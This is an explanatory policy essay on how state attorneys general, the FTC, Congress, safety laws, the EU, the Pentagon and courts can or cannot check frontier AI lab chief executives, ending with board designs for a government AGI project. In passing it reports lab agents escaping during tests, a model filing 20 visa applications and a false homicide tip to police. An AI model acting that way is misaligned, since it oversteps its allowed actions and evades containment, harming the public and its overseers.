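American officials have almost no direct power to replace a chief executive. The closest power they have comes from securities law, which lets a court bar someone who has defrauded investors from running a listed company. In 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Elon Musk of misleading Tesla's investors. He settled and gave up the chair of Tesla's board for three years, but he remained chief executive. This power is meant for people who deceive investors, so it would not apply to a chief executive who openly took a terrible risk.

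| Authority | What it can learn | What it can block | Decision it is known to have changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Plans to change who controls OpenAI | A restructuring, if a court agrees | OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control |
| Federal Trade Commission | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Unfair or deceptive business practices | None |
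| Congress | Answers to letters, and whatever a majority subpoenas | Nothing, unless it passes a law | None |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Facts that matter to investors | A share sale that hides those facts | None about safety |
| California, under its safety law | Safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents | Nothing in advance, though it can seek fines | OpenAI published a governance framework |
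| New York, under its safety law | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | None |
| European Commission | Company records and its own tests of models | Sales in the European Union | The same OpenAI framework, in part |
| White House task force | Incident reports, with no stated penalty for silence | Nothing | Possibly the timing of one Anthropic report |

### State attorneys general

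The clearest case of public officials changing a lab chief executive's decision is OpenAI's reversal of its plan to free its commercial business from its nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge, and that October it accepted conditions that put this in writing. Other critics had also opposed the plan, and Musk was suing over it, so the reversal was not due to the attorneys general alone.

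The attorneys general had unusual leverage over OpenAI because they already had legal authority over charities, and its investors were waiting for a restructuring that a lawsuit could have delayed for years. Neither office had to win in court because the threat of a lawsuit was enough. Their leverage was greatest before the deal closed, and it would be hard to repeat with other leading American labs because no charity controls them.

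On October 14, 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). They sued under consumer protection laws, which deal mainly with the products a company sells and how it describes them. The case could force OpenAI to change ChatGPT, but it is less likely to affect what Altman does with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

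### Subpoenas, letters and share prospectuses

On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long. Curi's source said the agency also planned to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation also covers METR, the research firm that OpenAI asked to audit the Hugging Face attack (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

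Sworn testimony could be valuable, as it was in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. But the FTC normally keeps its evidence confidential while it investigates, so a lab's directors and the public may learn little for a long time. The agency also has to show that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, which is easier if a lab exaggerated its safeguards than if it was honest about running dangerous tests. By early December, there was no public sign that the investigation had changed a decision by Altman or Amodei.

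Members of Congress have mostly written letters, which have made disputes public but have not visibly changed what a lab trained or released. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the attack and the dismissed safety researchers could not compel him to answer. Their party won both houses in November 2026 and takes control in January. In a November note, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas to follow.

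Securities law produced more information than Congress did. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, the law required it to explain in a filing who elects its directors. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing also revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. But the disclosure did not restrain anyone, and investors who could read about the founders' votes still bought the shares.

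### Safety laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a trivial sum for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but was not due to take effect until January 2027.

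OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* presents both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as models for Congress to adopt nationally. OpenAI's support may mean that the laws are sensible, or that they require little that the labs were not already doing. California's law helped prompt OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but no evidence has emerged that a state safety law has stopped a training run or delayed a release.

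The European Union has more power. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission test general-purpose models and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can also fine a provider 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

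The Act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in which the labs' agents escaped, which could obstruct the investigations. Even if those lawyers are wrong, the Commission can keep a model out of Europe but cannot stop a company in San Francisco from training it. A chief executive who valued a powerful model mainly for use inside the company could keep it off the European market and carry on. Losing that market would hurt an ordinary commercial launch, so the threat might well change a decision about one, though as of early December it was not known to have done so.

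### The White House asks

Federal policy toward the labs has swung back and forth. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to share information with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to NOTUS. His administration grew more cautious in the spring of 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed intelligence officials. On June 2, Trump signed an order that WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for examining new models' effects on cybersecurity.

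An earlier draft of the order would have invited companies to give the government access to a model 90 days before its public launch. The signed version changed this to 30 days before the developer planned to share the model with other trusted partners. The Washington Times (2026) notes that opposition to the draft has been attributed to Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. If that account is right, two chief executives helped weaken government oversight of their own companies that spring.

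In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that relies on independent audits and internal controls and leaves the companies to regulate themselves. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord also covers board oversight. The administration therefore responded to doubts about private checks mainly by asking the companies for more such checks.

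On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. Police in Philadelphia said they had also received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. On October 9, the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, announced that all AI companies must report such incidents and repair the damage. They called this "not optional" but named no penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

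The government learned about the visa applications only because Anthropic told it, about two months after most of them arrived. Anthropic published a report on its models' behavior late on the day the officials demanded openness. The demand may have led Anthropic to publish sooner, but the company had already started telling the agencies involved, so it may have planned to release the report anyway.

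The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of its leaders, the Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for labs to report breaches and other problems. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

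### What Congress might add

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
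- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into a chief executive's decisions, because evaluators working inside a lab could see models the lab never released. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. To become law, any of the three bills would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

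A power to block dangerous models depends on a workable definition of danger, because without one a lab could challenge almost any order to hold back a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law because several provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI does not define, and because government experts would develop some of the tests later, together with the companies being tested. It adds that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still have not settled which incidents companies must report.

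### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The federal government's harshest step against a frontier lab was meant to punish the company for keeping limits on its technology. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

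The two sides then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

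On February 27, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, publicly ordered it to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government can use this label to exclude a supplier that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic argued that this requirement made no sense if its technology was a threat, and told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

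### Two courts disagree

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26 and blocked one designation while the case continued. On April 8, three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the other. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

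The final rulings split the same way. In August, the San Francisco court found the designation before it unlawful. A November note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes this as a finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

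The majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Every lab can influence its models, so the same reasoning could apply to almost any lab. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

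The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. For now, the designation upheld in Washington stands and restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

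Amodei kept both limits through nine months of this pressure. Anthropic grew quickly in that time and listed its shares in November, so the financial harm seems to have been contained. The dispute shows that a government can have the power to hurt a lab badly and still be unable to change its chief executive's mind, though a smaller company, or one that depended on military contracts, might have given in.

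### OpenAI signs

OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract on the day of Hegseth's order, and a more explicit limit on domestic surveillance was soon added. The department had accepted a limit similar to part of what it had refused Anthropic. It may have objected less to the limit than to Anthropic's insistence on deciding the matter, or it may have wanted to make an example of the company, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

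On March 13, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A group of 149 former judges, several former heads of the armed services and the main technology trade associations also backed Anthropic. None of this changed Altman's decision to sell to the Pentagon. There is also no public evidence that the board of either OpenAI or Anthropic overruled its chief executive.

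### Who should limit military use?

The Pentagon's case is that the president and Congress, whom voters elect, decide when the country fights and what its forces may do. If each supplier could add its own rules, a general might discover mid-operation that a company's lawyers disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarizes the department's central point as a right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The argument is a serious one for anyone who worries about unelected chief executives, because Amodei was trying to set a limit on the use of force that no legislature had adopted.

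Anthropic's defenders can accept that the military need not buy Claude, but they object to punishing a company for the terms it offers. The department could have stopped at ending the contract and hiring OpenAI, but it also cut Anthropic off from other contractors' military work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that any American business could now face punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. "All lawful purposes" is also a weak limit when the law is out of date. Legislators wrote most surveillance law when watching millions of people required thousands of analysts, and AI could remove that obstacle without any change in the law.

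Elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide what the military may do, and they could do so openly by passing a law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. To do that, they do not need the power to ruin a supplier that declines to take part. A company's freedom to refuse also checks the government, much as a soldier's freedom to refuse an illegal order does, and the company's freedom would matter more if AI replaced the soldiers.

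The dispute complicates the case for state control. Aschenbrenner wants military and constitutional checks to replace the judgment of "random CEOs". But here a chief executive wanted tighter limits than the military did, and the judges in Washington were reluctant to second-guess the department during a war. Under a state project, there would also have been no outside company to refuse.

### Nvidia takes back Jensen Huang

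Political influence can also help a chief executive keep a job. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 as head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier labs use, after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that suspicion. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, less than two weeks later, and Trump claimed credit, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*.

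Nvidia's board cited input from the US government when it said that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The board had good reason to ask, because officials know more about foreign spies than directors do. But the government also decides which chips Nvidia may export, so the directors could hardly ignore President Trump's wish to have Huang back. It is unknown whether Trump's support decided the matter, because a politician may claim credit for something that would have happened anyway. Huang's return still brought him public scrutiny at a Senate hearing on December 3, where he apologized for falling short of the company's standards and answered questions about chip smuggling, PBS News reported.

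Nvidia is not a frontier lab, but the same thing could happen at one. A board that dismissed a chief executive today might have to deal with the White House as well as employees and investors, especially if the company held military contracts.

### A board for a state project

A government project to build the most advanced AI would still need someone to run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should pursue one. The main check on the project's leaders would be a board of civilian technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a model with more computing power than before, or to use a new model in certain ways in its own research.

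Before each major step, engineers would have to present evidence that it was safe, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If the board had five members, like the one that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons facilities, and needed two-thirds to approve, four members would have to vote yes, so any two could stop the project. At OpenAI, by contrast, a release may be able to go ahead unless the safety committee objects.

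The board would also be much better informed than OpenAI's was in 2023. Its members could visit data centers and question staff as freely as contractors on the site. Engineers would report to it at regular intervals, whenever computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on an agreed list. Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. An employee who disagreed with a decision could argue against it anonymously through a representative.

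The proposal does not provide for the board to dismiss the project's head. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety, leave strategy to other officials, and set aside the danger of concentrated power for separate work. A model that reliably obeys its operators might pass every technical test, so the board could do its job perfectly and still not stop an ambitious project head from using the model against political opponents.

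### Would it fail as OpenAI's board did?

OpenAI's directors reversed their 2023 firing of Sam Altman because employees and Microsoft could continue the work without them. The threat of a walkout would be weaker in a state project. If the government controlled most of the computing power, researchers who quit would have no comparable place to continue their work, so the board could make unpopular decisions without fearing that the whole project would move to a competitor.

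The president would replace Microsoft as the outsider whose support the board needed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the president nominate the board's members and the Senate confirm them, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which she considers perhaps the closest existing model. A president who preferred the project's head to its board might appoint a different board. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of the commission's five members, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* describes how the administration asked an appeals court to let it remove the head of the Copyright Office while she challenged her dismissal.

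He might also tell the project to continue without a vote. The members could sue, and a law that plainly required their approval would give them a stronger case than Anthropic had. But the judges who ruled on Anthropic's request in April were unwilling to interfere with the military's choices during a conflict, and they could see a race with China in much the same way. Even if the members won, the ruling might come after the model had finished training.

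Secrecy would make it harder for a state project's board to find allies. OpenAI's directors chose not to explain their decision to staff, but a state project's directors might be forbidden to explain theirs even if they wanted to. They would need a protected way to inform Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests an independent inspector, who could provide one.

Few boards have been able to veto a government's own strategic project. The four physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945 could only make recommendations. The nuclear weapons safety board has the right to enter facilities and to get an answer from the Department of Energy, but the department can reject its advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does make binding decisions, but mainly about power plants that other organizations run, and a government can overrule a utility company much more easily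 than it can overrule itself.

Congress could strengthen the board in ways the proposal does not cover. It could require the board's consent to appoint the project's head and let a supermajority of members dismiss that person. It could also make the project's funding stop automatically if training continued without approval, so the members would not have to win a lawsuit first. A president might still defy such a law, but he would need accountants and engineers to break it with him, and some of them might refuse.

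Another option is a project that several democracies own together, with a board that represents the countries paying for it. No president could dismiss the board members from other countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that much of an international project's benefit would come from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The country hosting the data centers could still seize them, so the partners would have to decide in advance where to build them and who would guard them.
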